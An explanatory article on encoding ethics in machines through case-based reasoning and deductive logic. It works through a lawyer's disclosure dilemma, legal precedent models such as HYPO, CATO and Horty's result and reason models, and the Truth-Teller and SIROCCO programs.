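# Encoding ethics in AI through case-based reasoning and deductive logic

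## What does it mean to encode ethics as cases or as rules?

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and moral philosophy that aims to build machines that can act in morally acceptable ways without a person deciding each case. Programmers in the field have encoded ethics explicitly in two forms, as cases and as rules. In case-based reasoning, the program stores decided cases, finds those most like a new situation, and reuses or adapts their outcomes. In deductive logic, the program stores rules and derives a verdict that must be true if the rules and the stated facts are true. Both forms are much older than computers. Courts follow earlier decisions and apply statutes, and moral philosophers have long argued from both examples and principles.

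*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 49 papers describing 48 such machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that researchers give two main reasons for the work: they fear what increasingly autonomous machines might do, and they hope that implementing an ethical theory will help people understand it better. Some would rather keep machines from acting alone wherever people disagree about the right course. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that holding a machine back is also a moral decision with harmful consequences, such as traffic accidents that autonomous cars might have prevented.

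In *Automating Moral Reasoning*, Slavkovik (2022) distinguishes moral decisions from ordinary ones by whose objectives, preferences and constraints the decider takes into account. Choosing a lunch purely by price, distance and taste is an ordinary decision. It becomes a moral one if the person prefers meat to tofu but ranks the vegan dishes higher because no animal suffers for them.

A machine can serve people's interests without representing them. A cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, because engineers designed them to. In his 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent uses general principles or other ethical information to work out what to do in a variety of situations. Moor describes it as acting from ethics and not merely according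 to it. (His scale also has a lower kind, things that merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and a higher kind, full ethical agents with consciousness and free will, chiefly normal adult humans.) Implicit and explicit agents can behave identically, so an observer may be unable to tell them apart from outside, and Slavkovik notes that sorting them requires access to the program. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes explicit agents as the field's main target, and both cases and rules are ways of building one.

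### One dilemma, two inferences

Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. McLaren and Ashley (1995) used this dilemma in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* to demonstrate a program that compares pairs of such stories. The dilemma also shows how differently case-based and deductive inference work.

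A deduction needs a rule, and lawyers have one. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), a lawyer owes the client explanations "to the extent reasonably necessary to permit the client to make informed decisions" about the representation. The argument then runs:

1. A lawyer must tell a client whatever the client reasonably needs to know in order to make informed decisions about the representation.
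2. Victor is this client's lawyer.
3. The client is deciding whether to leave the transaction to Victor, and reasonably needs to know, for that decision, that he has never handled one.
4. Therefore Victor must tell the client.

In symbols, let $L(x,y)$ mean that $x$ is the lawyer of $y$, let $N(y,p)$ mean that $y$ reasonably needs to know the fact $p$, and let $T(x,y,p)$ mean that $x$ must tell $y$ that fact. The rule is

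$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall p\;\big(L(x,y)\wedge N(y,p)\rightarrow T(x,y,p)\big).$$

Substituting Victor, the client and the inexperience into the rule and adding the two facts gives the verdict $T$. (Deontic logic, which has separate operators for the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden, would take the "must" out of $T$ and treat it as an operator.) Anyone who accepts the first three lines must accept the fourth. The conclusion holds as long as the premises do, even if Victor has spent a month studying such transactions or the client is an old friend.

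The difficulty is all in line 3. The Missouri rule doesn't mention a lawyer's experience. The D.C. Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct* have the same sentence, with a comment that the client should know enough to take an intelligent part in decisions about the aims of the representation and the means of pursuing them. Someone has to decide whether the lawyer's own track record is part of "the means" before the deduction can start, and either answer would be reasonable.

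Reasoning by analogy starts from a decided case instead of a rule. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a claim against a neurosurgeon by his patient Donna Johnson, who had an aneurysm at the back of the brain. According to her evidence, she asked how often he had done the operation she needed, and he said "dozens" of times. But he had operated on that type of aneurysm only twice, and never on a large one like hers. The surgery left her unable to walk. A jury found that he had not adequately informed her and that a reasonable person, properly informed, would have refused the surgery. The court held that the trial court had properly let the jury hear about his inexperience, because a reasonable patient would have considered it material to the decision.

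Victor, like the surgeon, is a professional about to attempt something difficult that he has not done before. Both know this while their clients do not, and both clients could go to someone else. But Johnson asked and got a false answer, whereas nothing in Victor's story suggests that his client has asked, and Victor is considering silence, not a lie. A mistake by Victor would more likely cost money than cause paralysis, as a surgeon's can. There are also no figures on how inexperience affects the risk in Victor's transaction, whereas Johnson's experts put the rate of death or serious impairment between twenty and thirty percent for a surgeon like hers, compared with the 10.7 percent reported by one of the best in the world.

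If the similarities matter most, Victor should tell, though his duty is weaker than the surgeon's was. That seems the better reading, since the court based its judgment on what a patient needs in order to decide, and Victor's client has a similar decision to make. But someone who thinks the false answer decided Johnson's case could let Victor keep quiet without contradicting the judgment, and the court did mention her direct question in its reasoning. An analogy supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Analogy is still a respectable way to argue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes explicit analogical argument as a distinctive feature of scientific, philosophical and legal reasoning since antiquity. The past case may itself be contested. *Disclosure of Experience as a Risk Factor in Informed Consent for Neurosurgery* (Banja, 2015)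 points out that how much professionals must disclose about their own experience has troubled medical law and medical ethics for decades.

### Statute and precedent

Lawyers use both kinds of inference. A statute has an official wording, which a court interprets and applies to the facts. A precedent is a decision that settled a disputed point of law, and later courts must follow it when the facts before them are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent from analogy, where the later case is only similar and the earlier decision guides the court but doesn't bind it.

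No two cases are identical, so "the same" has to mean the same in all relevant respects, and judgments rarely specify which respects are relevant. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The decision could be read as covering beverages, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can injure if carelessly made. The wider the description, the more later cases the decision governs. Johnson's case poses the same problem for Victor. It fits him well if it is read as a decision about professionals whose inexperience puts a client at risk, but it doesn't apply to him if it is read as a decision about surgeons.

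Precedents also differ from written rules in how courts apply them to new facts. Suppose a court has ruled that a person must give back property if (i) it came from a trust, (ii) the trustee transferred it in breach of trust, and (iii) the person paid nothing for it. A later recipient meets all three conditions, but she has since relied on the property, for example by pledging it as security for a loan. Applying the three conditions deductively would require her to return it. A common-law court may instead distinguish the precedent, that is, decline to follow it because of a relevant difference, and let her keep the property. The court's narrower ruling must retain conditions (i) to (iii) and still produce the old result on the old facts. Some theorists nonetheless regard precedents as rules that later courts have a limited power to amend. Others see them as applications of underlying principles,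 or as decisions on the balance of reasons in a particular dispute.

In practice, statute and precedent depend on each other. A Wisconsin statute required physicians to tell patients about viable alternative treatments and their benefits and risks, a rule the legislature had taken from earlier court decisions. Johnson's surgeon asked for a bright-line reading under which he had to disclose only the complications intrinsic to the operation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin refused, reasoning that what is material depends on each patient's circumstances. That decision then became guidance for applying the statute, and an older edition of the statute on the legal website Justia includes a one-sentence summary of it in the notes to the section.

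The legal model carries over to ethics except in how it treats past decisions. A court bound by a precedent follows it even if the judges think it was wrongly decided, because the earlier decision helps make the law. Individuals who come to doubt one of their own past decisions usually reopen the question. So a program's reliance on moral cases needs some other justification, for instance that competent people agreed on the outcomes.

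### Casuistry and principle

Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts from clear model cases, called paradigms, and compares harder cases with them. Theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries used the word for this method, as *Case Repositories* (2023) recounts. Later scholars rejected it because clever reasoners could manipulate it, but medical ethicists have since revived it. McLaren and Ashley take a modern, five-step version from the ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner identifies the principles and professional duties at stake, lists the possible actions, and works out the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. Then, for each action, the reasoner finds a real or invented paradigm in which that action would be justified, and asks which paradigm the present case most resembles. Victor might use Johnson's surgeon as the paradigm for telling,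 and for silence imagine a lawyer who has drafted hundreds of leases and now meets one with an unfamiliar clause. In this form of casuistry, principles matter from the first step but do not settle the case alone.

Other philosophers begin with a general theory and apply it to the case. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the available one that brings the greatest net well-being to everyone it affects. A utilitarian Victor would add up the likely gains and losses for the client, himself and any third parties, and speak if that produced the greater net benefit. Kantians ask whether a person could will the maxim behind an action, the personal rule it follows, as a law for everyone, and whether the action treats people as ends and never merely as means. A Kantian might object that if Victor stays silent to keep the work, he uses his client merely as a source of fees. W. D. Ross's version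 of duty-based ethics starts from several duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the situation. Victor would have to weigh the client's claim to honesty against any duty that silence might serve, and Ross gives no formula for doing so.

Researchers disagree about whether cases or rules are the better starting point for a machine. McLaren and Ashley view practical ethics, like law, as a domain where people must justify their decisions by argument but cannot deduce the correct answer, and they suggest that comparing cases could be useful there. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) argues that logic is a natural medium for programming ethical theories and dilemmas because ethicists have always stated them declaratively and used logic to reason about them. Victor's example partly supports both views. The proof is beyond dispute once someone has granted line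 3, but a lawyer would probably defend line 3 by citing a case like Johnson's.

Both approaches are attractive because they let people trace a verdict to its grounds. A deduction lists its premises and steps, so a client who dislikes the result can point to the premise they think is false. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* describes this comprehensibility as one of the most recognised advantages of logical representations. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that engineers can also check a rule-based system before anyone uses it, because the chosen theory stays fixed while the system runs. A case-based program can cite a past case and the similarities and differences it found, and a critic can argue that the case differs in a relevant way or offer a better one. Moor thinks such justifications are the most credible test of a machine's ethical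 competence, since humans often disagree about the verdicts themselves.

Four difficulties limit both methods. Programmers must specify moral terms and their exceptions in advance, and Charisi and colleagues hold that such terms can be implemented, if at all, only in one reduced interpretation. Encoding a situation as factors or propositions can drop details that would have changed the verdict. The cases and rules record the judgements of particular people, and others affected by a verdict may see the situation differently. Rival ethical theories can give different verdicts on the same facts, so the builders must choose between them or find a way for the machine to act under moral uncertainty, that is, without knowing which theory is correct.

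## How does a program reason from legal precedents?

Anyone who compares Victor's dilemma with Johnson's case has to pick out the facts that matter and decide which side each one helps. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built a program called HYPO that did this for American trade-secret law. (Ashley later worked with McLaren on the program that compares stories like Victor's.) In a trade-secret case the plaintiff, usually a company, has to show that information such as a design or a recipe was a valuable secret and that the defendant acquired or used it wrongfully. Defendants typically reply that the information was available elsewhere, or that they worked it out for themselves.

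### HYPO's three moves

HYPO held 33 decided cases and compared them along thirteen dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of a case that can help one side to a greater or lesser degree, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. Each dimension applies only under certain conditions (this one requires that the plaintiff disclosed the secret to someone), and typically four or five apply to a given case. According to *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021), ten of the dimensions have just two values, such as whether or not the defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change sides. The other three are the number of disclosures, the competitive advantage the defendant gained, and the plaintiff's security measures, which HYPO places on an eight-point scale.

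Given a new dispute, HYPO builds an argument in three moves. In a suit by USM Corporation against Marson Fastener, the argument for USM runs as follows:

1. HYPO cites a precedent that the plaintiff won and that resembles the new case as closely as possible. Here it is *Space Aero v. Darling*.
2. Speaking for the defendant, HYPO distinguishes the precedent. USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. HYPO can also offer counterexamples, here *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, two equally close cases that the defendants won.
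3. HYPO replies for the plaintiff. It can distinguish the counterexamples, stress any point on which USM is stronger than the earlier plaintiff, or look for a plaintiff who had disclosed at least as much as USM and still won.

HYPO ranks one precedent as closer to the new case than another only if it shares every dimension that the other shares with the new case, and at least one more. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with USM's case and *Automated Systems* shares two, but at least one of those two is not among the three, so HYPO ranks neither above the other.

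### CATO's factors

In the 1990s Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO, a program that taught law students to make these moves. Researchers have since given its tasks to language models. CATO replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, and a case either has it or lacks it. CATO has 26 factors, thirteen for each side, and links them to the legal issues a court has to settle. The table follows Bench-Capon and Atkinson's grouping, which assigns all thirteen plaintiff factors and ten of the defendant's to issues. Some factors bear on two issues.

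| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | It gave a competitive advantage; the product was unique | Others could reverse-engineer the product; competitors knew the information; it was obtainable elsewhere; the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum |
| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | The defendant agreed not to disclose it; the plaintiff took security measures; the plaintiff restricted what outsiders could do with it | The plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders; the plaintiff took no security measures |
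| Did the defendant use improper means? | Bribery of an employee; tools brought from the plaintiff; use of restricted materials; invasive techniques; deception | The defendant developed the information independently; the defendant reverse-engineered it |
| Did the defendant use the information? | Tools brought from the plaintiff; competitive advantage; use of restricted materials; identical products | The defendant developed the information independently; the defendant reverse-engineered it |
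| Was there a confidential relationship? | The defendant agreed not to disclose; a noncompetition agreement; the defendant knew the information was confidential | The plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations; the plaintiff waived confidentiality |

Reverse-engineering a product means working out its secret by examining it. CATO distinguishes whether the product could be reverse-engineered, which is relevant to the secret's value, from whether the defendant actually reverse-engineered it.

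The absence of a factor is usually not a point for the other side. Judges treated disclosure to outsiders as a reason to find for the defendant, but Ashley and Aleven found no judge who counted a lack of disclosures in the plaintiff's favour. Security measures are an exception. Judges said that taking none strengthened the defendant's case, so CATO has one factor for security measures and another for their absence. A case can have neither if the plaintiff took some precautions but not enough to count. Disclosures can also be too few to matter. In *A. H. Emery v. Marcan Products*, some outsiders had seen drawings of parts, and the court held that this did not necessarily destroy their secrecy. Someone therefore has to judge whether each factor is present before CATO can start.

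Only some differences between cases can be used to distinguish a precedent. If the plaintiff cites one, the defendant can point to a pro-plaintiff factor that the new case lacks or a pro-defendant factor that only the new case has. The other differences make the plaintiff's position stronger than in the precedent, so the defendant has no reason to raise them.

Even a usable distinction may matter little. CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy that runs from base-level factors through more abstract ones up to the issues. To downplay a distinction, the program looks for a related factor that can substitute for a missing one or cancel an unwelcome one. The two must share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and the nearer the ancestor, the more persuasive the reply. If there is no closely related factor, the other side can emphasise the distinction instead.

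*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses an invented dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had disclosed the information to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff cites a precedent with the same security measures and disclosures. The defendant answers that the defendant in the precedent used deception, which is absent here, and that nothing in the precedent suggested that the product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff can easily downplay both distinctions. Bribery can substitute for deception because both are improper means, and the information in the precedent was obtainable elsewhere, which weakens a plaintiff's case much as a reverse-engineerable product does.

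A purely formal version of this procedure also generates the reply that the bribery cancels the fact that the secret could be reverse-engineered. Bench-Capon finds such replies implausible, because one factor concerns how the defendant got the secret and the other concerns whether it was worth protecting. The program uses the hierarchy to separate good replies from merely possible ones.

### When does a precedent force the outcome?

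HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides and leave the user to decide between them. A program that has to reach a verdict must determine when the precedents require a particular decision. The philosopher John Horty formulated two models of this precedential constraint, the result model and the reason model.

Call the plaintiff $\pi$ and the defendant $\delta$. A fact situation $X$ is a set of factors. For either side $s$, let $X^s$ be the factors in $X$ that favour $s$, and let $\bar s$ be the opposing side. In the result model, a precedent with facts $X$ that side $s$ won forces a new situation $Y$ to go to $s$ if and only if

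$$X^s \subseteq Y^s \quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}.$$

The new case has every factor that favoured the earlier winner, and no factors for the other side that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. If the earlier party won, a party with at least as strong a case must win too.

The reason model also records why the court decided as it did. A case becomes a triple $c=\langle X,U,s\rangle$, where the reason $U\subseteq X^s$ contains the factors that the court thought sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. The decision then ranks sets of opposing factors. For a set $V$ that favours the loser and a set $W$ that favours the winner,

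$$V <_c W \quad\text{if and only if}\quad V\subseteq X^{\bar s}\ \text{ and }\ U\subseteq W.$$

A case base is a collection of decided cases. It is inconsistent if one case ranks $V$ below $W$ and another ranks $W$ below $V$. If a case base is consistent, a court's decision must keep it consistent. The precedents force an outcome if every decision that meets this requirement has that outcome. For a consistent case base, this can be tested by checking whether some precedent satisfies the two conditions of the result model with $U$ in place of $X^s$. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats the result model as the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes all of the winner's factors.

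*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama case about the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, shows the difference. On whether the recipe was worth protecting, there were two factors for Mason, security measures ($p_1$) and a unique product ($p_2$). The factor against him was that others could easily duplicate the drink, which CATO records as reverse-engineerable information ($d_1$). Mason won. Bench-Capon takes the reason to be $p_1$ alone, because the court did not mention uniqueness at this point and cited earlier cases in which courts had protected information that was easy to duplicate. (Two other factors in the case concerned the relationship between the parties, and can wait.) So the precedent is

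$$c_1=\big\langle\{p_1,p_2,d_1\},\ \{p_1\},\ \pi\big\rangle.$$

Now suppose a restaurant sues a rival over a sauce. The restaurant kept the recipe locked away, but the sauce is ordinary and a competent cook could copy it. The new situation is $\{p_1,d_1\}$.

Under the result model the court is free to decide either way. Mason had two factors on his side and the restaurant has only one, so $\{p_1,p_2\}\subseteq\{p_1\}$ fails and the rival can distinguish the precedent. Under the reason model the restaurant must win. If the court found for the rival, the only reason it could give is $d_1$, and its decision would rank $\{p_1\}$ below $\{d_1\}$, contradicting the ranking set by Mason's case. The missing $p_2$ makes no difference, because the earlier court did not rely on it.

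Next suppose that competitors also knew the recipe already ($d_2$), which makes the situation $\{p_1,d_1,d_2\}$. The result model still leaves the court free to decide either way, since another factor favoring the defendant cannot strengthen the restaurant's case. The reason model now leaves the court free as well. Mason's case established that $p_1$ outweighs $d_1$, but no court has yet weighed $p_1$ against $d_1$ and $d_2$ together. If the court finds for the rival, it has to include $d_2$ in its reason, because relying on $d_1$ alone would contradict Mason's case just as before.

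The reason model also accounts for the trust case described earlier, in which a court let a recipient keep property because she had relied on it. The three conditions of the original ruling were the reason in the precedent. Her reliance was a new factor in her favor, so the court could find for her without contradicting the earlier decision. Its decision then added a ranking for later courts to respect. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* defends the view that courts gradually build up a shared ranking of reasons, more than they create and modify rules. Such a theory is meant to explain how past decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them room to deal creatively with new situations, which is how the publisher's description of Horty (2025) presents the problem.

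The reason model's weak point is that somebody has to extract the reason from the judgment. Bench-Capon and Atkinson at first treat the uniqueness of Mason's product as the factor that defeated reverse-engineerability, but concede in a footnote that the court seems to have used the security measures. If the reason was uniqueness ($p_2$), the restaurant's case is free under both models, because its sauce isn't unique. The result model avoids such disputes but binds far fewer cases.

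Two other complications are easier to handle. First, a court may give several reasons, each sufficient by itself. The program can store a separate rule for each. Second, two factors may be weaker and stronger versions of the same thing. Suppose a defendant won because the plaintiff's disclosures to outsiders outweighed the uniqueness of the product. A later plaintiff with a unique product disclosed the secret in a public forum, which favors the defendant even more. But CATO has a separate factor for public disclosure, so the precedent no longer matches and doesn't seem to bind the later case. Bench-Capon and Atkinson fix this by recording the weaker factor alongside the stronger one.

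### Conflicting precedents

Real case bases are often inconsistent. Suppose a court faces $\{p_1,d_1,d_2\}$ and finds for the defendant, but gives $d_1$ alone as its reason, in spite of Mason's case. The new precedent is

$$c_2=\big\langle\{p_1,d_1,d_2\},\ \{d_1\},\ \delta\big\rangle.$$

Now $c_1$ ranks $\{d_1\}$ below $\{p_1\}$, and $c_2$ ranks them the other way round. Horty's original requirement that a court keep the case base consistent is useless here, because no further decision can make an inconsistent case base consistent again.

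Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a repair suggested by Horty, which forbids a court to add any *new* inconsistency. The court may then decide the restaurant's original case, $\{p_1,d_1\}$, either way, even under the reason model, because each decision would repeat an existing ranking. The precedents still constrain other cases. In a case with all four factors, the court may find for the defendant because of $d_1$ and $d_2$ together, but not because of $d_1$ alone. That would rank $\{p_1,p_2\}$ below $\{d_1\}$, which contradicts $c_1$ in a way that $c_2$ does not. Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permissible decision, so it never has to find for both sides at once. A program can also check permissibility efficiently, since the number of comparisons grows with the number of cases and not exponentially with the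 number of factors.

This repair limits the damage without saying which precedent was right. Courts have other ways of settling that. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with three disputes over secrets. In each of them the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product was reverse-engineerable:

- In the first case the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and won.
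- In the second the defendant had also used deception, and won.
- The third case, still undecided, has both the disclosure and the deception.

Under the result model, the first two cases require opposite outcomes in the third, and the factors alone cannot resolve the conflict. The first case requires a decision for the plaintiff, who has the same difficulties as the earlier winner and deception as an extra point in their favor. The second requires a decision for the defendant, who has the same points as the earlier winner as well as the disclosure.

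Di Florio and colleagues also record which court decided each case and when. A precedent binds only if it came earlier, from a court with authority over the present one, and has not been overruled by a court with the power to do so. An earlier paper, *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), also sets aside decisions made *per incuriam*, that is, in ignorance of a binding precedent. If the remaining precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Moral judgements have dates too, but there is usually no equivalent of a higher court, and a later judgement is not automatically better than an earlier one. A program that reasons from moral cases would need some other way to resolve conflicts between them.

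One purpose of this work is to check machine-learning programs that predict judgments. Such a program is a classifier, which sorts each combination of factors into a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant or, in these models, an open question. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the result model, a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier covers every possible combination of factors, reproduces all the recorded decisions, and never breaks the *a fortiori* rule. A prediction that breaks the rule is therefore a warning sign, even if the program is accurate overall.

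### Applying precedents issue by issue

Precedents can conflict, but a more common problem may be that they don't bind at all. With thirteen factors on each side, each party can have any of $2^{13}$ sets of factors, so there are

$$2^{13}\times 2^{13}=2^{26}=67{,}108{,}864$$

ways to set one party's factors against the other's. CATO had 148 cases. One precedent can govern many combinations through *a fortiori* reasoning, so nobody needs a precedent for each. Even so, Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider it unrealistic to expect enough precedents for significant guidance under the result model, because almost any new case will contain some difference that lets a lawyer distinguish them.

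The reason model helps only in part. It ignores extra factors for the winning side, but a single new factor for the losing side is enough to stop a precedent from binding a later case, even if that factor is irrelevant to the point the precedent settled. Suppose security measures outweighed reverse-engineerability in one precedent, and restrictions on outsiders outweighed disclosure to them in another. If a new case has all four factors, neither precedent binds it, even though the plaintiff seems certain to win, because the disclosure distinguishes the first precedent and the reverse-engineerability distinguishes the second. CATO could have downplayed both distinctions, but the formal model cannot.

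Bench-Capon and Atkinson's answer is to apply precedents to issues instead of whole cases. They take the issues from the *Restatement of Torts*, a published summary of the relevant American law, and connect them by strict rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plaintiff wins} &\leftrightarrow \text{trade secret}\wedge\text{misappropriated}\\
\text{trade secret} &\leftrightarrow \text{valuable}\wedge\text{kept secret}\\
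\text{misappropriated} &\leftrightarrow \text{improper means}\vee(\text{used}\wedge\text{confidential relationship})
\end{aligned}$$

The program uses precedents to decide the issues that appear on the right-hand side of a rule but have no rule of their own. It decides the rest by deduction, using a small deductive system on top of this kind of case-based reasoning.

The effect is clearest if Mason's case is the new case. The two factors left aside above are that Mason had disclosed his recipe in negotiations and that the defendant knew it was confidential. In *National Instrument Labs v. Hycel*, a defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed a disclosure in negotiations. In *K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool*, a product's uniqueness outweighed its being reverse-engineerable. Neither precedent binds under the whole-case reason model. *National Instrument* can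 be distinguished because Mason's drink was reverse-engineerable, and *K & G* because he disclosed his recipe in negotiations. If the precedents are instead applied issue by issue, *K & G* settles that the recipe was valuable and *National Instrument* settles that there was a confidential relationship. Nobody contested the remaining issues, so Mason must win.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson work through six real cases in an order chosen for illustration. The precedents force one of the six decisions under the whole-case reason model and three when applied by issue. Bench-Capon and Atkinson also cite an earlier comparison of programs that predict outcomes. IBP, a descendant of CATO organised around issues, made a prediction in 99.5% of cases, against 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. These percentages measure how often each program made a prediction, whether or not the prediction was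 correct. They are still relevant to the objection from $2^{26}$ combinations, which is about whether a program would have an answer.

Bench-Capon calculates how many precedents a complete system would need. In his arrangement no issue or sub-issue depends on more than five points, so each has at most $2^5=32$ possible combinations. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle every combination across the system, even under the result model, and IBP already used over 180 cases. This meets the objection in principle, but it assumes that all the needed combinations have come to court, which nothing guarantees. Bench-Capon calls the picture "rather sanguine" because the law changes, some past decisions were biased or mistaken, and factors often come in degrees.

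The method also needs an agreed list of issues. The *Restatement* provides one for trade-secret law, and a statute or court may provide one in other areas. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), for example, the US Supreme Court struck down state funding for religious schools and introduced a three-part test that gave later courts a list of questions to answer. Moral dilemmas outside the professions rarely come with such a list, so the builders of an ethical program would have to write one before they could use precedents this way.

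## How do programs compare moral dilemmas with past cases?

Truth-Teller, the program that McLaren and Ashley demonstrated on Victor's dilemma, compares cases by the reasons for and against telling the truth.

### Truth-Teller's four phases

Someone must encode each story before Truth-Teller can use it, recording who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else has a stake in it, and how these people are related. The encoding also lists the options open to the person who might tell the truth and the reasons for each. The relationships come from a list of about 80, and the reasons come from a hierarchy with four general ones at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

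McLaren and Ashley paired Victor with Terry, who coaches a Little League baseball team. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore this. The encoded reasons are as follows.

| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling | The client's right to information a buyer needs; the client's right to know that he is inexperienced; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules |
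| For silence | Financial gain; professional status | A competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

The program then works in four phases:

1. In the alignment phase, it pairs similar reasons and actions. The client's two rights to information line up with Terry's reason to enforce the rules, because all three are kinds of fairness. Terry's wish to set an example has no counterpart in Victor's case.
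2. In the qualification phase, it labels each reason by the trust and duty in the relationship, by how critical the consequences are, by whether the reason is altruistic, and by whether an ethical principle supports it. The client's right to know gets high trust and duty, because a client depends on a professional adviser. Fairness to the opposing players gets average trust and duty, so the program marks the shared reason as stronger in Victor's case.
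3. In the marshalling phase, it puts the comparison into one of five classes and selects the points to make. Victor and Terry have similar reasons both for telling and for silence. For that class, the program starts with the similarities and then collects arguments that one of them has the better case for telling.
4. In the interpretation phase, it turns the selected points into English, roughly one sentence for each.

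One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it ranks higher on at least one of the other labels and lower on none. Like HYPO's ranking of precedents, this test leaves many pairs of reasons unranked.

The finished text gives some reasons for telling that are stronger in Victor's case and others that are stronger in Terry's. Victor's client trusts him more than opposing players trust a coach. In Terry's case, children may learn from his example, and the advantage of keeping quiet is probably small. The program adds that all Terry's reasons for telling are principled and altruistic, whereas Victor might tell partly to win goodwill.

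That last argument is weak. Goodwill gives Victor another reason to tell, yet the program counts it against him. His client has just as much right to know when honesty is also good for business. The program treats impure motives for telling as if they weakened the case for telling.

Truth-Teller's output depends heavily on the class of comparison. In another pairing, Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as having murdered two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. The output starts with the difference in stakes, describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare, and does not address which one gives more reason to be truthful.

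McLaren and Ashley take a five-step method of casuistry from Carson Strong. Truth-Teller could help with the fifth step, deciding which paradigm the case most resembles, but it does not choose the paradigms. Terry's story isn't a paradigm, since it is a dilemma too. Even if the reasons for telling are stronger in Victor's story than in Terry's, that settles Victor's question only for someone who already thinks Terry should tell.

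The encoder has also made many of the moral judgments. One of the principles attached to Victor's reasons is that professionals should disclose their inexperience to people who depend on them. Truth-Teller takes this principle as given, though it is very close to the disputed third line of the deduction about Victor.

### What did the ethicists think?

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists, Strong among them, to grade the program's texts as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The first batch contained twenty comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and two comparisons by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The graders knew that the batch was mixed, but not which texts were human or how many. In a second batch, Truth-Teller compared Victor's case with five others, and the ethicists graded the five texts as a set. The mean scores, out of ten, were:

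| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, twenty random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Graders rated two of the program's texts above the weaker human one on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that the gap between program and people is only a rough estimate, because there were just two human texts and they did not compare the same pairs as the program. They describe Truth-Teller as "somewhat successful" and think the second batch did better partly because the graders could see how the program's approach changed from one comparison to the next.

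The written criticisms are more informative than the scores. Several ethicists criticized the lack of "what if" reasoning. A person advising Victor would ask what happens if he brings in an experienced colleague, but Truth-Teller treats the facts as fixed. McLaren and Ashley considered adding factors like HYPO's to address this. The ethicists also tended to question matches that were very general. One objected to the program grouping professional status and financial gain under "producing benefit". Almost any two dilemmas will match if the category is wide enough. Courts have the same problem when they decide how widely to read a precedent about a snail in a bottle.

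### SIROCCO's engineering cases

Someone has to give Truth-Teller the cases to compare, but McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, searches for relevant past cases itself. It works on engineering ethics, which has something close to case law. In 1954, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States created a Board of Ethical Review to give opinions on how the profession's code of ethics applies to particular circumstances. NSPE now lists more than 650 of the board's opinions.

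The engineering code of ethics is hard for a program to use. For example, it requires engineers to hold public safety paramount but doesn't specify whether approving a drawing without checking it breaches that duty. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, calls such principles open-textured, meaning that they have clear instances but no settled application to unforeseen cases. He considers it difficult, if not impossible, to define them intensionally, by stating conditions from which a program could deduce when they apply.

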